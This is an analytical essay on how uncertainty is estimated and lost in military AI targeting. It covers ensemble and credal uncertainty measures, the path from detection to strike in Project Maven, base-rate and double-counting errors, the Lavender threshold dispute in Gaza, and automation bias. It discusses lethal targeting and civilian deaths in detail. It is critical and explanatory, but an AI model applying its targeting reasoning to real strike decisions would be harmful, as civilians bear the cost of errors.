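A detector does not tell an analyst whether to ask for a sharper image or for a specialist. Ensembles offer a way to estimate this by dividing total uncertainty into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. The calculation uses entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread over the classes:

H(p) = −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i)

With two classes, the entropy is 1 bit if both have a score of 0.5, and 0 if one has a score of 1. The entropy of the ensemble's average score, H(p̄), is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the difference, which Wang and colleagues describe as the mutual information between the label and the model's weights:

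I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Suppose two ensembles of five networks each have to decide whether a vehicle is a launcher, and both give an average score of 0.5. In ensemble A, every network gives 0.5. In ensemble B, two networks give 0.02, two give 0.98 and one gives 0.5. (Five scores cannot average 0.5 if all of them are very close to 0 or 1.)

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
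| Total uncertainty | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 1.00 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.69 bits |

The networks in ensemble A all assign similar probabilities, with no class clearly ahead, which suggests that the image is ambiguous and a better one might help. Most of the networks in ensemble B assign a high probability to a single class, but they differ on which class. This suggests that the training images did not determine how to classify this case, so a specialist should examine that vehicle.

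### When the networks share a mistake

The formula can only measure epistemic uncertainty that appears as disagreement between networks. Suppose five networks trained on the same images of airliners all label a MiG-29 "Boeing 737" with a score of 0.99. The total uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, and the epistemic part is zero, although the training images included no fighters. Random starting weights do not guarantee that networks will make different mistakes. Shaya's radar networks, for example, relied on the ground around the vehicles whatever their starting weights.

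Supporters of ensembles can reply that, in the 2019 benchmark, random starts alone made scores much more trustworthy on corrupted images. Developers can also make the members differ more, for example by training some of them on radar images with the background removed. This would help with a shortcut the developers already suspect, such as the grass in MSTAR, but not with the fighter, because removing or rearranging parts of the airliner images cannot add a missing type of aircraft.

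Even the meaning of the aleatoric part is disputed. The networks in ensemble A may all give 0.5 because the image is blurred, or because none was trained on images of a launcher under snow camouflage. The formula counts both as aleatoric, so in the second case it would lead the analyst to request a sharper image that the networks still couldn't classify. Rey and colleagues chose not to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately, citing earlier work that found this difficult in practice.

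Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, also criticise the usual split, saying that people choose ensemble measures because they are intuitive or easy to compute, not because theory supports them. They propose to stop averaging. They argue that a single set of probabilities treats the odds as known, as with a fair coin, and cannot express ignorance of the odds. A credal classifier therefore returns a credal set, which contains several possible sets of probabilities and every mixture of them.

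With two classes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. If the five networks supply the possible probabilities, ensemble A gives the single value 0.5, while ensemble B gives the interval from 0.02 to 0.98. An analyst can see the difference without calculating entropy. One common way to quantify the uncertainty is to take the highest entropy in the set as the total and the lowest as the aleatoric part. For ensemble B these are 1 bit and 0.14 bits, which leaves 0.86 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

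An interval alone does not solve the problem of shared mistakes, because five scores of 0.99 produce an interval with no width. Caprio and colleagues try to deal with this by changing how each network computes its scores. For each class, the network estimates how typical the new image's features are and converts this into a number of "virtual" training examples, nⱼ. The score for class j is then:

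pⱼ = (1 + nⱼ) / [(1 + n₁) + (1 + n₂) + … + (1 + nₖ)]

Here k is the number of classes. Suppose a familiar tank gets 97 virtual examples for "tank" and none for "truck" or "launcher". Its score for "tank" is 98/100, or 0.98. A combine harvester that resembles none of the three should get almost no virtual examples for any class, so each score would be about one-third. Softmax could still give "tank" 0.98. If the uncertainty is too high, the classifier gives no label and reports which kind of uncertainty is responsible.

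Caprio and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of other methods and better detection of unfamiliar inputs, but they tested their classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, not satellite or radar images. Their guarantees also depend on the true probabilities lying inside the credal set. If the fighter's features are typical of a Boeing 737 in every network, each will assign that class many virtual examples, and the interval will be narrow and wrong.

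## Project Maven and the path from detection to decision

A classifier's uncertainty estimate can affect a decision only if it reaches the person making that decision. In the US military, detections increasingly reach that person through the Maven Smart System (MSS). This software gathers images and other data, marks possible targets and sends requests to strike them up the chain of command. Public accounts describe this path fairly well but contain almost nothing about what happens to a detection's score along the way.

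### From unwatched video to a targeting system

Project Maven began in 2017 because the Pentagon had more drone video than people to watch it. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, said in an interview reposted by TechYes that the military sometimes analysed as little as 4 percent of what it collected. Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps, who led the project, wanted algorithms to watch the footage. Google was the first technology partner. It left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the software company Palantir stepped in (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

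The project then moved from intelligence analysis towards artillery. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS through exercises in which soldiers find possible targets, choose among them and fire at practice targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) gives an early example from a base in North Carolina. One evening in 2020, a program scanned satellite images and flagged a decommissioned tank for soldiers to confirm. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

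In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) ran part of Maven as a "program of record", which has a secure place in the defence budget, but the corps' version of MSS had no such guarantee. Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that the Pentagon made MSS a program of record in March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports only that the deputy secretary of defense wrote in a letter that MSS would become one.

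Oversight of Maven has also moved away from the NGA. By September 2026, MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Hudson, citing Reuters, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

### Following one detection

A vision model might mistake a truck carrying a long water tank for a missile launcher in a satellite image. The image's resolution, viewing angle and cloud cover help indicate how uncertain the model's label is. Software could compare these with the conditions under which developers tested the model, and warn the user if they differ. No public account mentions such a warning in MSS. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators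 also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. In both cases people seem to have spotted the problem themselves, which is easier with a practice target whose identity they know.

The vision model might give the truck scores of 0.62 for "launcher", 0.35 for "truck" and 0.03 for "tank". It could pass on all three, along with its test record for that sensor and terrain. The second score would be valuable to an analyst because it shows which mistake is most likely. Probasco thinks the details of MSS should not be published while the military is using it, so outsiders do not know whether operators see any scores.

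If the threshold is 0.6, the truck appears as a detection labelled "launcher". Another vehicle with a score of 0.99 may look the same on the map. The software could display the score beside each box, along with the threshold and the number of detections just below it. There is no public information about what threshold Maven uses or who sets it.

MSS highlights images for intelligence analysts to review. An analyst who looked at the truck could add a probability term and a confidence rating, as Directive 203 requires for intelligence assessments. In the 2020 exercise, however, the program only prompted the analyst to confirm the detection with a yes or no. If an analyst thinks the object is probably a launcher but might be a truck, and clicks "yes", the next person doesn't learn about the doubt.

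The system then combines the detection with other data. Maven's sources include drones, radar, satellites and text, so a radio intercept might appear beside the supposed launcher. A record of which original observations support each claim would be the most useful thing to pass on at this stage, because without it nobody later in the process can tell whether two pieces of evidence are independent.

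Soldiers draw up a list of targets from the combined picture. They remove those that are not lawful or valid, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. The list could include an overall probability for each target, with a sentence on what would change it. A ranking by military value alone would put a doubtful launcher above a truck identified with certainty. MSS can also show users different information depending on their role and security clearance. This protects secret sources, but a commander could receive a target without being told about the weaknesses an analyst saw in the evidence.

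A person in the chain of command makes the final decision on the strike. Manson describes a targeter who approves the system's suggestions by clicking "accept". The click records agreement, but not how sure the targeter was. Army leaders hope MSS will allow 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. The corps' targeting cell has about 20 people and has matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If those 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

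Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. In the same remarks, quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, he praised AI tools for cutting processes from hours or days to seconds. A human may still make the final decision, but someone who has a minute to approve a target shown as a map symbol has little to check the machine's output against, and people tend to accept such output without enough checking (automation bias). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, whom the programme interviewed, considers the line between this kind of decision support and an autonomous weapon superficial for this reason.

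After a strike, MSS can store an assessment of the damage. If the system also kept the original scores, engineers could compare the two to find out how often detections scored near 0.6 or 0.9 had been right in real operations. The comparison would leave out targets that analysts dismissed, because those get no damage assessment, but it would still be better evidence than a test on old images.

### Accuracy in tests

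The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report that it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven did far worse in snow. The comparison covered various types of imagery, according to Nordot, so the averages may hide large differences between sensors.

These figures are old, and the models may have changed many times since, as developers worked in 90-day cycles. Bot Mutiny reports that Manson's book contains figures for an even older generation of models, whose detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times below 10 percent. In 2026 Khlaaf put the baseline reliability of AI used in warfare at 30 to 60 percent but did not name a test. No newer measurement of Maven seems to be public, though the Pentagon probably has some,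 since it hired MORSE Corporation to test the system continuously.

Even an up-to-date figure of this kind would not be enough to judge a detection. "Correct 60 percent of the time" could refer to Maven's recall or to its precision. The reported comparison also omits the false-alarm rate, which matters most for rare targets.

In a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers, a model much better than the one Bloomberg described might flag 90 percent of the launchers and only 1 percent of the other vehicles. It would produce 18 true detections and about 100 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its detections would be launchers. On the American scale, an analyst would have to call it "very unlikely" that a given detection was a launcher, although the map might show 118 identical symbols labelled "launcher".

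Human review improves this, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose analysts recognise 84 percent of the real launchers and reject 84 percent of the false ones. They keep about 15 true detections and 16 false ones, so roughly half of the confirmed targets are still wrong. The 84 percent figure comes from Bloomberg and may not fit this use. The calculation also assumes that people and the model make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a water tank that the model misclassifies as a launcher may also look like one to a person.

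### Two reports, or one report twice

The remedy for a weak detection is more evidence. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new report:

odds after the report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the example above, the model's ratio is 90 percent divided by 1 percent, or 90. The odds that a random vehicle is a launcher are 20 to 9,980, and multiplying them by 90 gives 1,800 to 9,980, which is a probability of 15 percent, as before.

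Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a launcher is hidden in a certain barn. A drone detection with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. An independent report from an informant, also with a ratio of 9, then raises them to 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

But the informant's report may only repeat the drone detection, perhaps because a local officer saw it on the map and mentioned it to him or her. The report is then equally probable whether or not there is a launcher, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50 percent. An analyst who does not know this will treat the two sources as independent and put the probability at 90 percent. On the American scale, the judgement changes from "roughly even chance" to "very likely" without any new evidence.

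This can happen in several ways in a system that combines many feeds. An analyst may write a report based on a Maven detection, and the software may then take in that report as text. Two models may also examine the same image, since Probasco found that the programme sometimes hired several vendors to develop computer vision algorithms for the same task. The models would produce two detections, but both would depend on the same shadow and blur.

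Models like these differ somewhat, so their agreement adds some evidence. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 9 on its own, with 90 percent recall and a 10 percent false-alarm rate. Suppose also that the second model repeats 95 percent of the first's correct detections and 60 percent of its false alarms. The second detection then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and raises the probability in the barn example from 50 to 61 percent.

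Software could catch exact copies by listing the original images, intercepts and witnesses behind every claim and counting each only once. Public accounts don't show whether MSS does this. Such a list would not reveal that two models had learned the same shortcut, such as relying on the grass in MSTAR images. To measure shared errors, developers have to run both models on the same labelled images and count how many both get wrong.

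### Models that feed other models

Khlaaf describes military AI as a series of algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws. She claims that their errors build on one another, which is true when a later model uses an earlier one's output without accounting for the chance that it is wrong.

Suppose a vision model is 70 percent sure that a vehicle is a launcher. A second model takes the label and concludes that the site belongs to a missile unit, which is 90 percent likely if there really is a launcher. A third concludes that the unit is preparing to fire, which is 80 percent likely if it really is a missile unit. If each claim can be true only when the one before it is, the probability of the last is:

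0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.50

If the screen shows only the last model's score, the commander sees 80 percent. The third model is working correctly, but it received only the label "missile unit", so its score could not include the uncertainty of the other two. A threshold in the middle of the chain causes the same problem, because once software has reduced scores of 0.62 and 0.99 to the same label, no later model can recover the difference.

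Chaining models does not necessarily increase error. If the second model also had an independent radio intercept, and passed on a full set of probabilities instead of one label, it could lower the estimated probability that the vehicle was a launcher. Whether Maven's models exchange probabilities or only labels is not public.

Language models make it harder to pass uncertainty on. They compute the probability of the next word, not the probability that a statement is true. A language model that summarises several reports could turn "possible launcher" into "launcher", and the new sentence would have no score for anyone to question. Language models can also mistranslate. Khlaaf cites an Associated Press investigation of Israeli forces in Gaza, which reported that a language model translated an Arabic word for a payment as "payload", and people ended up on a target list before someone caught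 the mistake.

Khlaaf also says that the Pentagon has confirmed using Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to help with targeting decisions. Wikipedia's article *Project Maven* lists Anthropic as a contractor that withdrew from the project in 2026.

On 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces hit an elementary school in Minab. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* reports that between 175 and 180 people died, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. Much of the early coverage was about whether Claude had selected the school. Khlaaf said it remained unclear whether AI had played any part. To find out, an investigator would need a record of the data, model outputs and human decisions that put the building on a target list, and nobody has published one.

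### The vehicle near Barisha

Even a correct detection leaves out information, as a strike in Syria shows. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle some distance away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

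A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened another review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

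Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. If her account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, as its developers had trained it to do. But a score for "vehicle" is no evidence of whether the people inside are fighters, so even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 would have given the commander no more reason to attack than a score of 0.6.

It is not known what the commander saw on a screen or heard by radio, or whether anyone stated how uncertain the identification was. Without Maven, the vehicle might have passed unnoticed. Higher recall therefore meant that somebody had to judge more objects quickly, during a raid, with most of the cameras pointing elsewhere.

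### What the Somalia figures can show

Shabibi's investigation, published in November 2026 by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, also looked for an effect across many strikes. According to Manson, Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by American special forces. The investigation compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after Maven's arrival. Bot Mutiny gives the results, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

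| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The change from one strike in seven to one in five could also easily have arisen by chance, because it compares about 9 strikes with a little over 30.

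Maven could have caused the increase in strikes, because it is meant to find more targets and speed up decisions about them. But the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. Until then, forces there needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The Intercept (2020) dates the looser rules to March 2017. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

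One case from the later period points to human error. In April 2018 a drone strike on a pickup truck killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes a task force that watched live video and carefully logged each "adult male" who got in or out, yet mistook the woman and child for a man. The published account of the inquiry attributes this to confused and sometimes inexperienced staff. It does not mention any role for Maven in the strike.

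The records also have limits. Airwars compiles them from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and documents obtained by journalists. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the change of record-keeper falls inside the later period. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for inclusion can cause strikes by other forces to be counted as American. The Airwars page estimates that declared or likely American actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians in the whole campaign since 2007, but the minimum figures for the four years alone add up to 104, which is above the low end of that range. The new analysis may have included less certain cases, or Airwars may have revised its records.

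A fair test of Maven would compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes firm conclusions about its role almost impossible, according to The Intercept's article. The article also reports no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a reasonable reply to supporters who claim it did, but the same data also cannot establish that Maven increased harm.

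Palantir answered the investigation by calling Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. A defence official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* similarly called MSS a "better layer of protection" for civilians, but neither the official nor Palantir offered figures.

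The US military itself may not be able to supply error rates for Maven in real operations. In February 2024 it bombed Iranian-backed groups in Iraq and Syria, and an official later said that Maven's algorithms had helped to choose targets. One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The military acknowledged that he had probably died in the attack but, as Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports, could not say whether that strike had used AI. Calculating error rates would require a record linking each detection to the strike that followed, and staff to investigate the results. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, which might have done some of this work, has shrunk from 40 people to nine.

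## Lavender and the choice of a score threshold

Outsiders do not know what threshold Maven uses. The most detailed public account of an army changing a threshold in wartime concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that the system works this way. The type of model is not public, so Lavender may not be a deep network, but choosing a threshold raises the same problems for any model that produces scores.

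### What six officers told +972 Magazine

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published with its sister outlet Local Call, relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said that Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost all of them from 1 to 100. It was trained to identify the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it gave high ratings to people who shared them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine that uses features such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

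In earlier wars, the army had a list of a few dozen senior militants and checked the evidence on each one. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever their rank. About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified 90 percent of them as affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why it had selected each person or checking the underlying intelligence.

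One officer, called B. in the article, said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and checked only that the person was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the military wings have no female members. This check could not detect a male civilian who had been listed by mistake.

B. also said that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but that its length depended on where the army "set the bar". On days when the officers ran out of targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted at them to produce more.

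The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean that it ended at about the time the army approved the lists. Another said that tens of thousands of people were added to a tracking system some weeks later. The officers may have seen different parts of the operation.

### The military's account

In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the IDF denied using any artificial intelligence that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack.

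In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes three human decisions. An analyst identifies a target after examining the intelligence, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The rules require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for every strike. Analysts may not identify someone as a target solely because the person is in Lavender. The IDF also maintains that the tool makes errors less likely by giving analysts easier access to relevant, current information.

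Some of the disagreement may come from the difference between rules and practice, since the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers give their account of what people did. But the two sides also disagree about what kind of tool Lavender is. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 lectured on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military had first used in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. According to +972 Magazine, the lecturer said "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people make the final decisions.

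The lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist, but the lecture does not show how carefully officers checked the results in the later war. In Ynet's *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט*, security officials gave a description closer to the lecture's in September 2026. They confirmed that the military uses algorithms for "incrimination", its term for establishing that someone is a target, but said that at least two people are involved before any strike.

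### Later reporting

The dispute returned in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the 2024 article, directed it with Rachel Szor. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them from intelligence, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026). The IDF answered on 1 October that AI had never independently selected targets. It also said the interviewees usually knew only the early intelligence stages of the process, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026). The Guardian, which produced the film, rejected the description of the participants as junior officers. It said the investigation drew on classified documents and more than 100 sources, according to Maariv's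 *אחרי תגובת צה"ל*.

The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the 24 witnesses discuss many different subjects and that the film reuses material from Abraham's earlier investigations. The film therefore does not provide 24 confirmations of the Lavender story. The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak concluded in a June 2026 paper that the use of Lavender seriously violated international law. But Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that they relied on journalists' reports, particularly Abraham's, so their agreement with him about the changing threshold is not independent evidence for it.

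Two of the officers in the 2024 article also said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and separate reporting supports this. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and found that the limit for a pre-planned strike rose to 20 on 7 October 2023, according to a summary in TheWrap's *‘NAZA’ Claims About IDF Action in Gaza Deserve a Closer Look*, a column critical of Abraham. The IDF says that such numbers determine which commander must approve a strike and do not give permission to kill that many people.

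No outside inquiry seems to have tested Lavender. Human Rights Watch sent the IDF detailed questions in May 2024 and reported in its September press release, *Gaza*, that it had received no answer. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The IDF says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents from the war, but it has not published an error rate for Lavender.

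### What a rating might measure

Human Rights Watch infers from the lecture that the tool used positive-unlabelled learning. Developers use this method when they have some confirmed examples of what they are looking for and a much larger group of unlabelled cases. Here the confirmed examples would be known militants, and the unlabelled cases would be everyone else in Gaza, including militants the army had not yet identified.

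Without a correction, a model trained to separate these two groups estimates how likely someone is to be a *known* militant. Suppose the army knew a quarter of all militants, and those it knew were typical of the rest. A person with a 20 percent chance of being a known militant would have an 80 percent chance of being a militant, known or not. Developers can make this correction only if they know what share of all militants the army has identified.

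The known militants were probably not typical either. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If so, the model was trained mainly on more senior militants, and the army then used it to find junior ones. That would be a distribution shift, which is one reason not to read a rating of 90 as a 90 percent probability.

Human Rights Watch says that applying the method to a whole population involves a great deal of unsubstantiated guesswork. Checking a sample is the normal way to test such guesses, so what the reported check measured matters a great deal.

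### What the 90 percent figure establishes

Sampling error is a minor concern with a sample of that size. If the reviewers examined 300 people and judged 270 to be correctly identified, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share correctly identified would run from about 86 to 93 percent.

The figure is an estimate of precision, because the reviewers drew the sample from people whom Lavender had selected. It does not measure how many militants the system missed. It also applies only to the threshold and conditions of those weeks. One source told +972 Magazine that people in Gaza change phones constantly in wartime, lose them or give them to relatives. A model that depends on phone data could therefore become less accurate even if nobody changed it.

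The reviewers' judgements could also be wrong. If only 80 percent of the people on a list are militants, reviewers who accept all of those and half of the people listed by mistake will report a precision of 90 percent. They are likely to make such mistakes if they look at the same phone records as the model. For example, if a man has a militant's old phone, its records may lead both the model and the reviewers to classify him as a militant.

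Even with perfect information, reviewers would need to define membership of an armed group. Anyone close enough to a vehicle can see whether it is a missile launcher, but membership has no such clear boundary. One of the officers asked whether it includes someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago. Under the IDF's rules, a person is a lawful target if he or she belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities.

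The reported sample used affiliation with Hamas as its standard, which is looser than membership in Hamas's military wing. But +972 Magazine treats the two standards as the same when it writes that the other 10 percent were not members of the military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could count as a correct result under the first standard and an error under the second. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the reviewers shared this broad definition, they would have counted similar people as correct, and the 90 percent figure would partly reflect agreement between the reviewers and the developers.

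Results from later strikes might not correct the figure. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a partisan piece from Turkey's state broadcaster, cites a later +972 article as reporting that when people were killed after being flagged, the army recorded all of them as terrorists. If that is true, the army's own records would make the system look almost perfect.

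### The same model at two thresholds

An invented example shows why a precision figure should be reported with its threshold. A system gives everyone in a region a score between 0 and 1, and 3,000 of them belong to an armed group. At a threshold of 0.9, the system lists 1,000 people, 900 of them correctly. Officers check a sample and report that the system is 90 percent accurate. Later they want more names and lower the threshold to 0.7.

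| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.7 | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listed | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Listed correctly | 900 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Listed wrongly | 100 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Precision | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| Members missed | 2,100 | 1,200 | −900 |
| Recall | 30% | 60% | +30 points |

The model has not changed, and the old audit was accurate when the officers did it. But someone who applies its 90 percent figure to the new list will expect 300 mistakes, when there are 1,200. The last column matters most for the decision to lower the threshold, because it shows that more than half of the people the lower threshold adds do not belong to the group.

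Something similar may have happened to the real figure. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists a "10% identification error margin" among Lavender's features, as if it were a fixed property of the system. TRT Haber applies the 10 percent to all 37,000 people and gets about 3,700 errors. But the length of the list changed with the threshold, and nobody has reported a sample taken when it peaked at 37,000. If the army had lowered the threshold between the check and the peak, the true number of errors was probably higher than 3,700.

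### Weighing one error against another

To choose a threshold, someone has to weigh missed members against wrong listings, whether or not they do so explicitly. Let p be the probability that a person is a member, M the harm of missing a member and W the harm of wrongly listing someone. Listing the person does less expected harm than leaving him or her off if

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W/(W + M)

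If scores are true probabilities, a threshold of 0.9 means treating a wrong listing as nine times as bad as a miss. A threshold of 0.7 means treating it as only about 2.3 times as bad. An officer who lowers the threshold because the day's list is too short also lowers this ratio, perhaps without thinking about either harm.

If the scores are badly calibrated, the officers do not get the ratio they chose. In the invented example, the lower threshold adds 900 members and 1,100 other people. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if missing a member is at least 1.2 times as bad as wrongly listing someone. Yet officers who took the scores as probabilities would believe they were still treating wrong listings as the worse error.

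The formula is also too simple for strikes on homes, which can kill a whole family whether or not the system identified the target correctly. The laws of war limit the choice of threshold too because, as Human Rights Watch notes, they presume that a person is a civilian.

Some officers defended the trade. One argued that a junior militant was not worth the time needed to verify him, and that the army had to accept the margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious because grief and anger do affect judgement, but it works only if the army knows the error rate at the threshold it uses. The published accounts mention only one check.

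### Who chose the threshold and who knew

No public account names the person who set Lavender's threshold. The lecturer's use of "we" suggests that Unit 8200's data scientists set it, while B.'s account suggests that the threshold could change from day to day with demand for targets. Another officer said he had once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect he considered this a serious decision, and said senior commanders did not make such decisions.

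It is also unclear who learned of a change. Neither the officers nor the IDF has said whether a commander approving a strike could see the target's rating, the threshold that day or the date of the last check. What the commander could see matters less if the IDF is right that an analyst had already examined the intelligence on each person. If the officers' account is right, the commander may have had only the 90 percent figure to rely on.

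Officers could have kept the figure up to date without another large audit. In the invented example, they could have checked 100 of the 2,000 people added by the lower threshold. They would have found about 45 members, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 35 to 55 percent for the share of members among those added. They could have given the commander that result before anyone acted on the longer list.

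## What people do when shown a model's confidence

A commander who receives a precision figure, or an analyst who sees a score beside a label, still has to decide how much weight to give it. Researchers have studied this decision in experiments with crowd workers, members of the public in nine countries and cadets at West Point. Scores change how often people follow a model but improve their decisions much less, mainly because participants seldom had useful information that the model lacked.

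### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by confirming the model's label of "launcher" for a truck. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a launcher because the model did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output despite having good reason to believe it.

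Trusting an automated system too much or too little can be fatal. In 2003, failures in the automatic tracking and identification systems of the US Patriot missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of using the automated settings by default. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

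Telling people to trust machines more would make accidents from too much trust more likely, and telling them to trust machines less would make accidents from too little trust more likely. Designers therefore want people's trust to match the model's reliability in each case. The obvious way to try to do this is to show a confidence score for each case.

### Scores that changed trust but not accuracy

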